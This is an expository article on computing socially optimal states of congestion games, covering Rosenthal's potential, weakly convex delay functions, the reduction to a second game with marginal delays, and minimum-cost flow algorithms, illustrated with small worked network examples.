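# Computing a socially optimal state of a congestion game with weakly convex delay functions

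## Congestion games, total delay and the socially optimal state

In game theory, a congestion game models players who share resources that get slower as more players use them, such as drivers sharing roads or computing jobs sharing machines. Each player picks a set of resources, and the delay on a resource depends only on how many players picked it. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, introduced the model and proved that every such game has at least one stable outcome, in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Meyers and Schulz (2008), in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games*, describe the two applications Rosenthal proposed, travellers on a road network and firms whose production processes use the same inputs.

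Most of the literature on congestion games studies where selfish players will end up. A socially optimal state is the assignment of players to resources that is best for the players as a group, meaning the one with the smallest sum of delays. Finding it is an optimisation problem, and its difficulty depends on the shape of the delay functions, especially whether they are weakly convex, and on which sets of resources the players may choose.

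### The model

A congestion game has N players and a finite set of resources. Each player has a collection of allowed strategies. A strategy is a set of resources used together, such as all the roads on one route. A state consists of one strategy for each player. The load xᵣ on a resource r in a state is the number of players whose strategy contains r.

Each resource r has a delay function dᵣ. When i players use r, each of them experiences delay dᵣ(i), and a player's delay is the sum of the delays on all the resources in that player's strategy. The delay functions are nondecreasing, so an extra user never makes a resource faster, but they can otherwise be quite irregular. Each is a list of N numbers, dᵣ(1), …, dᵣ(N), which can stay flat for ten users and then jump.

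Delays can also be negative. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2018) allows this because a negative delay represents a profit, and a profit that shrinks as more players share a resource fits the same model. In one of the paper's examples, the resources are the 21 taxi shifts in a week, and each driver chooses at least five shifts a week and at most one a day. As more drivers work a shift, each of them serves fewer clients.

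In a network congestion game, the resources are the arcs (one-way links) of a network, and a player's strategies are the paths from their origin to their destination. A game is symmetric if all players have the same set of strategies. A network game is symmetric when all players have the same origin and destination.

### Total delay, counted by players or by resources

Take a small symmetric network game with four players, all travelling from s to t through a network with two intermediate points, u and v. It has five arcs:

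- s→u and v→t each have delay i when i players use them;
- s→v and u→t each have a constant delay of 4;
- u→v has delay 0.

There are three routes: s-u-t, s-v-t, and s-u-v-t, which uses the zero-delay arc from u to v. Suppose two players take s-u-t and the other two take s-v-t. The table shows each player's delay on each arc.

| | s→u | u→t | s→v | v→t | u→v | Player's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
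| Player 1 (s-u-t) | 2 | 4 | | | | 6 |
| Player 2 (s-u-t) | 2 | 4 | | | | 6 |
| Player 3 (s-v-t) | | | 4 | 2 | | 6 |
| Player 4 (s-v-t) | | | 4 | 2 | | 6 |
| Load × delay | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 24 |

The total delay of a state is the sum of all the players' delays, here 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24. Adding up the bottom row gives the same number, and it has to, since both sums run over the same entries. In general the column for resource r contains xᵣ entries, all equal to dᵣ(xᵣ), so it adds up to xᵣ·dᵣ(xᵣ), and

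total delay = sum over players of each player's delay = sum over resources of xᵣ·dᵣ(xᵣ).

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, derives the second form from the first by reversing the order of summation. This is the table argument written in symbols. The second form is more useful for computation because it contains only the loads. If players 1 and 3 swap routes, the bottom row of the table doesn't change. We can therefore minimize the total delay by finding the best loads, if we can then split those loads into one valid strategy per player.

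If all four players take s-u-v-t, the arcs s→u and v→t each carry four players, so each player's delay is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and the total delay is 32. Summing over the arcs gives the same total, 4·4 + 4·0 + 4·4 = 32.

### Equilibrium and Rosenthal's potential

A pure Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a state in which no player can lower their own delay by switching to another strategy while all other players keep theirs. The state with total delay 24 is not an equilibrium. A player on s-u-t has a delay of 6. If that player switches to s-u-v-t, the load on s→u stays at 2, the middle link adds no delay and the load on v→t rises to 3, so the player's delay falls to 2 + 0 + 3 = 5.

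The state with total delay 32 is a Nash equilibrium because no player gains by switching paths alone. A player who switches from s-u-v-t to s-u-t still shares s→u with the other three and has a delay of 4 + 4 = 8, the same as before. Switching to s-v-t also gives a delay of 8. However, all four players would be better off in the first state.

Why should a congestion game have an equilibrium at all? Many games have none in which each player commits to a single strategy. The proof rests on a function that assigns a number to each state, known as Rosenthal's potential:

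potential = sum over resources of dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(xᵣ).

A resource with no users contributes nothing. The potential resembles the total delay, but for each resource it adds up the delays at every load from 1 to xᵣ, whereas the total delay counts the current delay dᵣ(xᵣ) once for each user.

**Claim.** When one player switches strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own delay.

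**Proof.** Let the player move from strategy A to strategy B while the others keep their strategies, and let xᵣ be the load on resource r before the move.

- On a resource that is in both A and B, or in neither, the load does not change. Neither the potential nor the player's delay changes there.
- On a resource in A but not in B, the load drops by one. The potential loses its last term, dᵣ(xᵣ), which is what the player was paying there.
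- On a resource in B but not in A, the load rises by one. The potential gains the term dᵣ(xᵣ + 1), which is what the player now pays there.

Adding up over all resources, both changes equal the sum of dᵣ(xᵣ + 1) over the resources joined minus the sum of dᵣ(xᵣ) over the resources left. ∎

An equilibrium therefore exists. The game has finitely many states, so some state has the smallest potential. No switch from that state can lower the potential, so no player can lower their own delay by switching, and the state is an equilibrium. Roughgarden points out that this argument assumes nothing about the delays. It works even if they fall as more players join.

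*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives a version of the proof that makes the potential easier to understand. The players enter the game one at a time, and we assign each player the delay they meet on arrival, ignoring everyone who comes later. The assigned delays add up to the potential, whatever the order of arrival, so we can assume that the player who is about to switch arrives last. That player meets the full loads, so their assigned delay is their actual delay. A switch then changes only this assigned delay.

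The claim also implies that selfish switching must stop. Every improving switch lowers the potential, so no state can recur, and the players are at an equilibrium once none of them has an improving switch left. However, Fabrikant and colleagues show that some games have starting states from which every equilibrium is exponentially many switches away.

In the four-player example, the potential of the two-and-two state is (1 + 2) + (4 + 4) + (4 + 4) + (1 + 2) = 22. After one player switches from s-u-t to s-u-v-t, the potential is 21 and that player's delay has fallen from 6 to 5, so both drop by 1, as claimed. The total delay rises from 24 to 25, because the switch also raises the delay of each of the two players already on v→t from 6 to 7.

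With all four players on s-u-v-t, the potential is 2·(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 20. This is lower than in the two-and-two state (20 against 22), although the total delay is higher (32 against 24). The game illustrates a remark by Fabrikant and colleagues that the potential has no natural interpretation as social welfare. Minimising the potential gives an equilibrium, while minimising the total delay gives a socially optimal state. In this game no state is both, because only the two-and-two split over the outer routes attains the least possible total delay of 24, and that split is not an equilibrium.

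The network has the same shape as the one in Braess's paradox, where adding a zero-delay road increases everyone's travel time. Roughgarden presents the paradox with one unit of infinitely divisible traffic, and the new road raises every traveller's delay from 3/2 to 2. Multiplying these values by four gives the 6 and 8 above. The correspondence is slightly less exact with four indivisible travellers, because the game has other equilibria besides the one where everyone's delay is 8.

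### Who would want the optimum

In many applications the players do not choose for themselves, so a socially optimal state is useful even if self-interested players would abandon it. Meyers and Schulz mention a central planner who has to keep the total delay down, for instance when balancing jobs across machines or distributing bandwidth. Jobs do not choose their machines, so the assignment does not need to be stable. Stability is also unnecessary when players work together, like the drivers of a single delivery company, who delay each other on the road but have no reason to compete.

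A planner who routes independent drivers is in a weaker position. In the example, sending two players along each outer route would reduce the total delay from 32 to 24, but the planner would then have to keep all four off the middle link, where any one of them would have a delay of only 5.

The optimal state is useful even when nobody can impose it. It is the baseline for measuring how much selfish behaviour increases total delay. Meyers and Schulz also cite Anshelevich and colleagues, who showed that in certain games one can start from an optimal state and reach an equilibrium that is provably not much worse. That method is practical only if one can compute the optimal state.

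### What it means to compute it efficiently

The four-player game has three routes and therefore 3⁴ = 81 states, few enough to check individually. With 30 players on the same network, there are 3³⁰ states, about 206 trillion. But the players are interchangeable, so only the number on each route matters. This leaves 15 cases for four players and 496 for thirty, which are easy to check.

The shortcut works only because there are just three routes. A network of 51 junctions in a row, with two parallel roads from each junction to the next, has only 100 arcs. But a traveller from one end to the other makes 50 two-way choices and so has 2⁵⁰ routes, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many to list even for a single player. Meyers and Schulz note that trying all combinations is efficient if the input lists every strategy and the number of players is a fixed constant, but that in a network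 the number of strategies can be exponential in the number of nodes and arcs.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length. Doubling the input length multiplies a cubic running time by eight, but it squares a running time of 2 to the power of the input length, so faster computers barely help in the second case. The input to a network game consists of the network and N delay values for each arc. Because each added player lengthens the input, an algorithm whose running time is proportional to a power of N can still count as polynomial.

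The length of the input also includes the digits of the delays, and some polynomial-time algorithms take more steps when the numbers have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and comparisons, depends only on how many numbers the input contains, and the numbers produced along the way stay of manageable length. Converting all the delays from minutes to microseconds would therefore add no operations. The algorithms of Del Pia and colleagues are strongly polynomial, with a running time polynomial in the number of players, the number of resources and the number of constraints that describe the strategies.

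The negative results use the notion of an NP-hard problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this game have a state with total delay at most 100?" is in NP because a suitable state serves as the proof, and its delays are easy to add up. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP. To prove that computing the least total delay is NP-hard, one translates each instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into a congestion game whose least total delay determines the answer. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small, so the difficulty does not come from huge delays.

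NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. P ≠ NP is still a conjecture, though few researchers in the field doubt it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports two proofs from November 2026 of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

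When an optimal state is too hard to compute, one can look for a state that is provably close to optimal. An α-approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and always returns a state whose total delay is at most α times the minimum. In the four-player game, the state with everybody on s-u-v-t has a total delay 32/24 = 4/3 times the minimum. For some congestion games, no α-approximation algorithm exists for any finite α unless P = NP. Suppose that delays cannot be negative and that it is NP-hard to decide whether the minimum total delay is zero. If the minimum is zero, then α times the minimum is also zero, so an α-approximation algorithm must return a state with no delay. Checking whether the returned state has zero total delay would therefore solve the NP-hard decision problem in polynomial time.

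## Weakly convex delays and the change to a second game

When a player joins a resource, the total delay rises by that player's own delay at the new load plus any extra delay for the players already there. For many kinds of strategy sets, whether one can compute a socially optimal state efficiently depends on how this increase changes as more players join the resource.

### What one more user adds

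The marginal total delay of a resource is the rise in its total delay when the i-th user joins:

m(i) = i·d(i) − (i−1)·d(i−1).

For the first user the subtracted term is 0·d(0), so m(1) = d(1), and any number will do for d(0). Rearranging the terms separates the two effects:

m(i) = d(i) + (i−1)·(d(i) − d(i−1)).

Here d(i) is the newcomer's own delay, and the rest is the extra delay for the i−1 users already there. A toll equal to this extra delay would make the newcomer take them into account. In the four-player network, the arc v→t has delay i. A third player on it adds m(3) = 9 − 4 = 5 to the total delay, 3 for the newcomer and 1 for each of the other two.

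A delay function is weakly convex if its marginal total delay never falls:

m(1) ≤ m(2) ≤ … ≤ m(N).

If we plot the resource's total delay i·d(i) against the load, the curve must run straight or bend upwards. The delay of a single user, d(i), has more freedom. Subtracting m(i) from m(i+1) gives

m(i+1) − m(i) = (i+1)·(d(i+1) − d(i)) − (i−1)·(d(i) − d(i−1)).

For i = 1 the last term vanishes, and the condition is d(2) ≥ d(1). For larger i, each increase in the delay must be at least (i−1)/(i+1) times the increase before it. This fraction is 1/3 for i = 2, 1/2 for i = 3 and 3/5 for i = 4, and it approaches 1 as the load grows. So the delay may flatten out, quite fast at low loads, but it cannot abruptly stop rising.

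**Claim.** Every nondecreasing convex delay function is weakly convex.

**Proof.** A delay function is convex if its increases never get smaller, so d(i+1) − d(i) ≥ d(i) − d(i−1). Since the delays are nondecreasing, neither increase is negative. In the formula for m(i+1) − m(i), the larger increase has the larger factor, i+1, and the smaller increase has the smaller factor, i−1. The difference is therefore at least zero. ∎

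The claim fails for convex delays that decrease with load. For example, delays of 3, 2, 1 at loads 1, 2, 3 are convex because their differences are constant, but load times delay is 3, 4, 3, so m decreases from 3 to 1 to −1.

### Which delays pass

The table applies the definition to six delay functions at loads 1 to 4. M stands for a large positive number.

| Delay d | d(1), …, d(4) | Load × delay | m(1), …, m(4) | Weakly convex? |
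|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | yes |
| √i | 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 | 1, 2.83, 5.20, 8 | 1, 1.83, 2.37, 2.80 | yes |
| 1 − 1/i | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | yes, only just |
| step | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | no |
| capacity step | 0, 0, M, M | 0, 0, 3M, 4M | 0, 0, 3M, M | no |
| adjusted capacity step | 0, 0, M, 3M/2 | 0, 0, 3M, 6M | 0, 0, 3M, 3M | yes |

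The converse is false. The square root, for example, is not convex, because its successive increases shrink from 0.41 to 0.32 to 0.27. But they shrink slowly enough that each new user still adds more to the total delay than the last one did.

The function 1 − 1/i flattens as fast as the definition permits. Its increases are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and each increase after the first is the smallest allowed fraction of the one before. The same shape appears whenever players share something of fixed size. In the example of taxi drivers choosing shifts, if i drivers divide a shift's C clients equally, each driver's profit is C/i, which the model treats as a delay of −C/i. The shift's total delay is −C for any number of drivers, so m is −C, 0, 0, 0, and so on. A more realistic shift might have 100 clients and drivers who can each serve at most 30. Then one to five drivers serve a total of 30, 60, 90,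 100 and 100 clients respectively, so m is −30, −30, −30, −10, 0, and the delay is again weakly convex.

The step function 0, 1, 1, 1 models a resource that has no delay for a single user and a delay of 1 for each user when there are two or more. The second user adds 2 to the total delay, because both users now have a delay of 1. The third user adds only 1, since the delays of the first two don't change. This drop from 2 to 1 violates weak convexity. In a game with only two players, the same resource would satisfy weak convexity, because the list of added delays would end at 0, 2.

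The capacity step, which describes a resource with room for two, fails for a similar reason, since the third user adds 3M and the fourth only M. The remedy is easy. Raising d(4) from M to 3M/2 makes m equal to 0, 0, 3M, 3M. More generally, for a resource with capacity c, we can set the delay to 0 up to load c and to K·(1 − c/i) at each load i above it. The resource's total delay above capacity is then K·(i − c), or K for each surplus user. If K is large enough and some state keeps every resource within its capacity, no socially optimal state overloads the resource, so the exact delays above the capacity don't matter.

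The step 0, 1, 1, 1 cannot be fixed this way. Loads of three and four may well occur in a good state, and changing the delays there would change the problem. Meyers and Schulz use steps of both kinds to prove that finding the optimum is NP-hard for general nondecreasing delays.

Most delay functions used in applications are easy to show weakly convex. Because m depends linearly on d, a weakly convex function stays weakly convex when we add a constant or another weakly convex function, or multiply it by a positive number. Every power i, i², i³, … is nondecreasing and convex, and therefore weakly convex, so every polynomial with nonnegative coefficients is too. This includes the standard formula for road traffic, αi⁴ + β, where β is the travel time on an empty road.

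### One condition, several names

Papers on congestion games have three names for this condition, and one of the three also appears with a different meaning.

Meyers and Schulz call such delays "convex nondecreasing". Here "convex" refers to load times delay, so √i is convex nondecreasing although it is concave. They note that such delays are automatically nondecreasing, which follows from the formula for m(i+1) − m(i). The case i = 1 gives a nonnegative first increase, and each later increase is at least a nonnegative fraction of the one before.

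*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) calls a delay function "semi-convex" if load times delay is convex. Del Pia and colleagues use the term "weakly convex". Neither paper's definition compares m(1) with m(2), but both papers assume that delays are nondecreasing. Since m(2) − m(1) = 2·(d(2) − d(1)), this assumption implies m(1) ≤ m(2), so all three definitions describe the same functions.

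The exception is a technical report by Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*. It defines a delay function as weakly convex if the differences d(i+1) − d(i) of the delay itself never decrease as i grows. This is ordinary convexity, which excludes √i and 1 − 1/i. The definition appears in a discussion of spanning-tree games, in which the resources are the edges of a graph and each player picks a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a cycle. For an efficient way to compute social optima in these games, the report cites *Finding Minimum Congestion Spanning Trees* by Werneck, Setubal and da Conceição (1999).

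Taken literally, the 2006 definition is also too broad, because it allows decreasing delays. With four players, the function (i − 3)² gives the delays 4, 1, 0, 1. Their differences −3, −1, 1 are increasing, so the function meets the definition. Yet Ackermann and colleagues prove that computing a social optimum is NP-hard in spanning-tree games with delays from this family. The two results are consistent under this definition only if delays are also required to be nondecreasing, or if P = NP. The condition on m excludes the function, since the first two values of m are 4 and −2. Del Pia and colleagues state the result of Werneck and colleagues for nondecreasing delays that satisfy the condition on load times delay.

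Ackermann and colleagues make a more serious mistake in a remark after the 2006 definition, where they say that any socially optimal state is also an equilibrium when delays are weakly convex. The four-player network is a counterexample to this general statement. Its delays, i, 4 and 0, are nondecreasing and have constant differences, so they satisfy every version of the definition. But its only optimal split, with two players on each outer route, is not an equilibrium.

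Perhaps the remark holds for spanning-tree games, the setting in which it appears? It does not. Take two nodes with two parallel edges between them, so that a spanning tree is a single edge, and let the edges have delays 2i and 5. With two players there are three cases:

- Both players use the edge with delay 2i. Each has a delay of 4, and the total is 8.
- The players split. Their delays are 2 and 5, and the total is 7.
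- Both players use the edge with delay 5, and the total is 10.

The split is optimal, but the player with delay 5 could reduce it to 4 by joining the other player. To avoid parallel edges, one can add a third node and replace one of the edges with a path of two edges, with delays 5 and 0. In the resulting triangle, the optimum is still 7, and the split is still not an equilibrium.

However, a socially optimal state is always an equilibrium of a different game, in which the delay functions are m instead of d.

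### Total delay as the potential of a second game

Given any congestion game, we construct a second game with the same players, resources and strategies, but give each resource r the delay function mᵣ in place of dᵣ. The two games have the same states, and a given state puts the same load on each resource in both. The argument that connects the games has four steps.

1. *On each resource, load times delay is a sum of marginal total delays.* Writing out the sum for load x gives

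   m(1) + m(2) + … + m(x) = [1·d(1) − 0·d(0)] + [2·d(2) − 1·d(1)] + … + [x·d(x) − (x−1)·d(x−1)] = x·d(x).

The sum telescopes to x·d(x), because each product from 1·d(1) to (x−1)·d(x−1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

2. *The total delay of a state in the original game is its potential in the second game.* Adding the identity over all resources turns the left side into the sum of mᵣ(1) + … + mᵣ(xᵣ), which is Rosenthal's potential for the delays mᵣ. The right side becomes the sum of xᵣ·dᵣ(xᵣ), which is the total delay.

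3. *If the original delays are weakly convex, the second game has nondecreasing delays.* This is the definition of weak convexity. The second game is therefore an ordinary congestion game.

4. *Any method that finds a global minimum of the potential in ordinary congestion games with these strategy sets also finds a socially optimal state.* One runs the method on the second game and reads the resulting state as a state of the original game.

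In the four-player network, the arcs s→u and v→t have delays 1, 3, 5, 7 in the second game. The constant delays 4 and 0 do not change, since m(i) = 4i − 4(i−1) = 4 and likewise for 0. In the second game, the state with two players on each outer route has potential (1 + 3) + (4 + 4) + (4 + 4) + (1 + 3) = 24, and the state with everyone on s-u-v-t has potential 2·(1 + 3 + 5 + 7) = 32. These potentials equal the total delays of the two states in the original game.

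The two-and-two state, which was unstable in the original game, is an equilibrium of the second game. A player on s-u-t has a delay of 3 + 4 = 7. Moving to s-u-v-t would make it 3 + 0 + 5 = 8, and moving to s-v-t would make it 4 + 5 = 9. The move to s-u-v-t would therefore raise the player's delay by 1, the same amount by which it would raise the original game's total delay, from 24 to 25.

Del Pia and colleagues use this argument to prove that one can compute a socially optimal state in strongly polynomial time in the symmetric games they study. The argument needs a global minimum of the second game's potential; an arbitrary equilibrium would not be enough. Their earlier theorem states only that an algorithm finds an equilibrium, so they rely on its proof, which shows that the algorithm does this by finding a global minimum of the potential.

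Setting up the second game takes little computation. Each value m(i) takes two multiplications and two subtractions, one of them to get i − 1. In absolute value, m(i) is at most 2N − 1 times the largest delay, so the numbers grow by only a few digits. If the delays are integers, so are the values of m.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Dividing the telescoping identity by the load shows that d(i) is the average of m(1), …, m(i). The running averages of any nondecreasing list of numbers therefore form a weakly convex delay function whose marginal total delays are the original list. For example, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 has the running averages 1, 3/2, 2, 5/2. So for a fixed collection of strategy sets, minimising the total delay with weakly convex delays is the same problem as minimising the potential with nondecreasing delays, and algorithms and hardness results for one apply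 to the other. Weak convexity therefore does not make the optimum easy to find unless the strategy sets also have a helpful structure.

Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, present a more general version, which they describe as a well-known reduction. Suppose a planner wants to minimise a sum of costs f(x), one for each resource, where each cost depends only on the load on that resource. Any such cost splits into

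f(x) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(x) − f(x−1)].

The constants f(0) don't affect which state is best, and the differences f(x) − f(x − 1) serve as the delays of a new game. These delays are nondecreasing exactly when f is convex. Total delay is the case f(x) = x·d(x). The same reduction works for a planner who wants to minimise total maintenance costs or noise, as long as each resource's contribution is convex in its load. It doesn't work for minimising the delay of the worst-off player, because that delay can't generally be written as a sum of terms that each depend only on one resource's load.

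### The identity holds for all delays, the algorithms need convexity

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument hold for any delays. For the step function with delays 0, 1, 1, 1, the marginal total delays are 0, 2, 1, 1. The first three add up to 3, which is the total delay of three users with a delay of 1 each. The delays in the second game then go up and down, but the game still has equilibria, and its potential is still the total delay of the original game. Only step 3 fails, so the known algorithms are no longer guaranteed to work.

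The algorithms for networks and for totally unimodular constraints both replace each resource by N slots with prices m(1), …, m(N), each with room for one player, and then look for the cheapest way to fill slots. They don't have to fill the slots in order. This is harmless if m never falls, because the first x slots are then a cheapest choice of x slots, and together they cost x·d(x). If m falls somewhere, an algorithm can skip an expensive slot and take a cheaper later one, so the x slots it fills can cost less than x·d(x), the actual cost of x players using the resource.

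Three players each choose one of two links. Link A has delays of 0, 1 and 1 for one, two and three players, so its slots have marginal delays of 0, 2 and 1. Link B always has a delay of 1.5. For each load on A, the table lists the true total delay beside the total for the slots with the smallest marginal delays.

| Players on A | Players on B | True total delay | Cost of the cheapest slots |
|---|---|---|---|
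| 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The slot method would put two players on A, filling the slots that add 0 and 1 to the total delay and skipping the one that adds 2. The total delay would appear to be 2.5, but it is actually 3.5, and the minimum is 3. With three players and two links, one can find the minimum by checking the four rows. Checking every state is generally impractical in larger games, and the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary nondecreasing delays, even in symmetric networks.

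### A local minimum is not enough

Every improving move in the second game lowers the total delay of the original game by the amount the moving player saves. This suggests starting from any state and letting players make improving moves with respect to m until nobody can improve. This procedure works in the four-player network. If everyone starts on s-u-v-t and the players move one at a time to s-u-t, s-v-t, s-u-t and s-v-t, the total delay falls from 32 to 29, 26, 25 and 24.

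In general, the procedure stops at an equilibrium of the second game. Such a state is a local minimum of the total delay, meaning that no single player can lower it by moving. Kleer and Schäfer point out that the equilibria of a congestion game are exactly the local minima of its potential. A socially optimal state is a global minimum of the total delay, and several players may have to move at once to reach it.

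A network in Fotakis (2008), *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, illustrates the gap. Three players travel from s to t, either by a direct arc or through three pairs of parallel arcs, choosing one arc from each pair. The direct arc has delay 5i, and the other six arcs each have delay i.

Suppose all three players avoid the direct arc. In each pair, two players share one arc and the third uses the other alone, and each player is alone in exactly one of the pairs. Every player then has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The direct arc would also cost 5, and switching arcs within a pair doesn't help anyone, so this is an equilibrium. Its potential is 3·(1 + 2) + 3·1 = 12. If instead one player takes the direct arc and the other two use separate arcs in every pair, the potential is 6·1 + 5 = 11, which is the global minimum.

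Fotakis uses the example to compare the total delay of the equilibrium with the optimum. With running averages, we can also use it to show that a local minimum of the total delay need not be optimal. Let the six arcs have delay i + 1 and the direct arc 5(i + 1). The marginal total delays are then 2i and 10i, twice the delays in the original network, so each state's total delay is twice the potential just computed. No single move lowers the first state's total delay of 24, but the optimum is 22.

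A procedure that also tried neutral moves could escape this local minimum, because moving one player to the direct arc keeps the total delay at 24, and an improving move then reduces it to 22. Some local minima cannot be escaped this way. Suppose two jobs have to run on two machines, A and B, each with delay 10i. Job 1 runs directly on B but needs a converter on A, which adds a delay of 1. Job 2 runs directly on A but needs its own converter on B, which also adds 1. If each job is on the machine where it needs a converter, the total delay is 11 + 11 = 22. Swapping the jobs reduces it to 20. If only one job moves, both are on the same machine with a delay of 20 each, one still needs its converter, and the total rises to 41. If the converters add 19 instead of 1, the local minimum has a total delay of 58, the optimum is still 20, and moving a single job raises the total to 59.

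Improving moves can also take very long to reach an equilibrium. Ackermann and colleagues construct symmetric network games with starting states from which every sequence of best responses to an equilibrium is exponentially long. A best response is a player's best available strategy given the others' current choices. Because any nondecreasing delays can serve as the delays of a second game, the same can happen to a planner who lowers the total delay by changing one player's strategy at a time. In symmetric networks, however, a global minimum can be computed efficiently by solving a flow problem, so finding the best state can be easier than waiting for the players to reach any equilibrium.

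The distinction disappears for some networks. A network is extension-parallel if one can build it from single arcs by repeatedly placing two pieces side by side or attaching one arc to the front or back of a piece. Parallel links are the simplest case. Fotakis's network is not extension-parallel because it has pairs of parallel arcs in a row. Kleer and Schäfer credit Fotakis with the result that every equilibrium of a symmetric game on an extension-parallel network is a global minimum of the potential. Fotakis also proves that the players reach an equilibrium after at most N moves if delays are nonnegative and nondecreasing and each mover switches to a best response.

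Both results apply to the second game when the original delays are nonnegative and weakly convex, because m(i) is then at least d(i) and never decreases. On such a network, a planner can start from any assignment and reach a socially optimal state in at most N changes by rerouting players one at a time, each to the route with the smallest sum of marginal total delays. In the game with two links of delay 2i and 5, one change is enough. When both players use the 2i link, each has a marginal total delay of 6, compared with 5 on the other link, and moving one player reduces the total delay from 8 to 7.

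## Networks with a common origin: minimum-cost flow

With the second game, finding a socially optimal state becomes finding a state with the smallest potential. When all players in a network start at the same node, this is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms have existed since the 1950s.

### The flow problem

A flow assigns an amount to each arc of a network. At every node, the amount arriving must equal the amount leaving, except where the problem specifies a supply or a demand. Each arc has a capacity, the most it can carry, and a fixed cost per unit. A minimum-cost flow has the lowest total cost of all flows that meet the supplies and demands and exceed no capacity. The tenth unit on an arc costs as much as the first, whereas the delay on a congested arc depends on how many players use it, so we first have to translate the game into a minimum-cost flow problem.

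Another obstacle is that flows can be fractional, while each player must take a single route. But if the demands and capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow also consists of whole numbers, as Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022) note in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*.

To see why, suppose a minimum-cost flow has a fractional amount on some arc. At each end of the arc, the flow in minus the flow out is a whole number, so another arc there must also have a fractional amount. Following fractional arcs, regardless of their direction, therefore eventually forms a loop. We can push a little flow around this loop by adding to the arcs that point in the direction we push and subtracting from the others. The cost changes at a constant rate, and pushing the other way changes it at the opposite rate. This rate must be zero, since otherwise one of the two directions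 would lower the cost. We can therefore keep pushing without changing the cost until some arc on the loop has a whole amount, and repeat until no fractions remain.

### One copy of each arc for each player

In the symmetric network game considered here, N players travel from s to t, and each arc has nonnegative delays and marginal total delays m(1), …, m(N).

1. Replace each arc by N parallel copies that join the same two nodes. Each copy has capacity 1, and the i-th copy has price m(i).
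2. Find a cheapest whole-number flow of N units from s to t.
3. Count the copies of each arc that the flow uses. This count is the arc's load.
4. Split the loads into routes. Start at s and follow arcs that still have some load until you reach t. Assign this route to a player, reduce the load on its arcs by one, and start again. The walk can't get stuck on the way, because as many units leave each intermediate node as enter it.

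**Claim.** If the delays are weakly convex, the cheapest flow costs exactly as much as the smallest total delay of any state.

**Proof.** Every state corresponds to a flow that uses the first x copies of each arc with load x. The costs of these copies add up to x·d(x) by the telescoping identity, so the cost of the flow equals the state's total delay. A minimum-cost flow therefore has cost at most the smallest total delay.

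For the other direction, take a cheapest whole-number flow and suppose that it uses copy j of some arc while an earlier copy i is free. Moving the unit from copy j to copy i changes the cost by m(i) − m(j). This is at most zero because m never falls. The move affects nothing else, since both copies join the same nodes. Once no such move is left, the flow uses the copies of each arc in order, and its cost is the sum of load times delay. The routes from step 4 then form a state with this total delay, or a smaller one if the flow contained cycles that no route uses. ∎

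Meyers and Schulz published this argument for weakly convex delays and credit Chakrabarty and colleagues (2005) with an earlier proof for linear delays. The basic idea is much older. Kleer and Schäfer call the reduction folklore and trace it to Dantzig and to Ford and Fulkerson, who founded the theory of network flows.

The proof needs weak convexity only for the move from copy j to copy i. Without it, the flow can skip a high-cost copy and have a lower cost than the total delay of any state. In the game with links A and B, for example, skipping the slot with cost 2 gave a flow cost of 2.5, although the total delay was 3.5.

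Forbidding the flow to skip copies does not repair the method. A rule such as "use the second copy before the third" is neither a capacity nor a balance condition at a node, so the loop argument no longer works and the minimum-cost solution may be fractional. Unless P = NP, no other efficient change can repair the method for all nondecreasing delays.

### The method on the four-player network

With the original delays of the four-player network, the four copies of s→u have prices 1, 3, 5 and 7, as do the four copies of v→t. Every copy of s→v and u→t has price 4, and every copy of u→v has price 0.

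One way to find a minimum-cost flow is to send one unit at a time along the available route with the lowest cost, where a new route can undo parts of earlier ones. Adding a unit to an arc with load x costs m(x + 1). Going backwards along the arc removes a unit from it, which costs −m(x). The possible forward and backward moves make up the residual network.

| Unit | Cheapest route in the residual network | Price | Loads on s→u, s→v, u→v, u→t, v→t | Total delay so far |
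|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s to u to v to t | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | s to u to v to t | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 8 |
| 3 | s to v, back to u, then to t | 4 − 0 + 4 = 8 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 16 |
| 4 | s to v, back to u, then to t | 4 − 0 + 4 = 8 | 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 | 24 |

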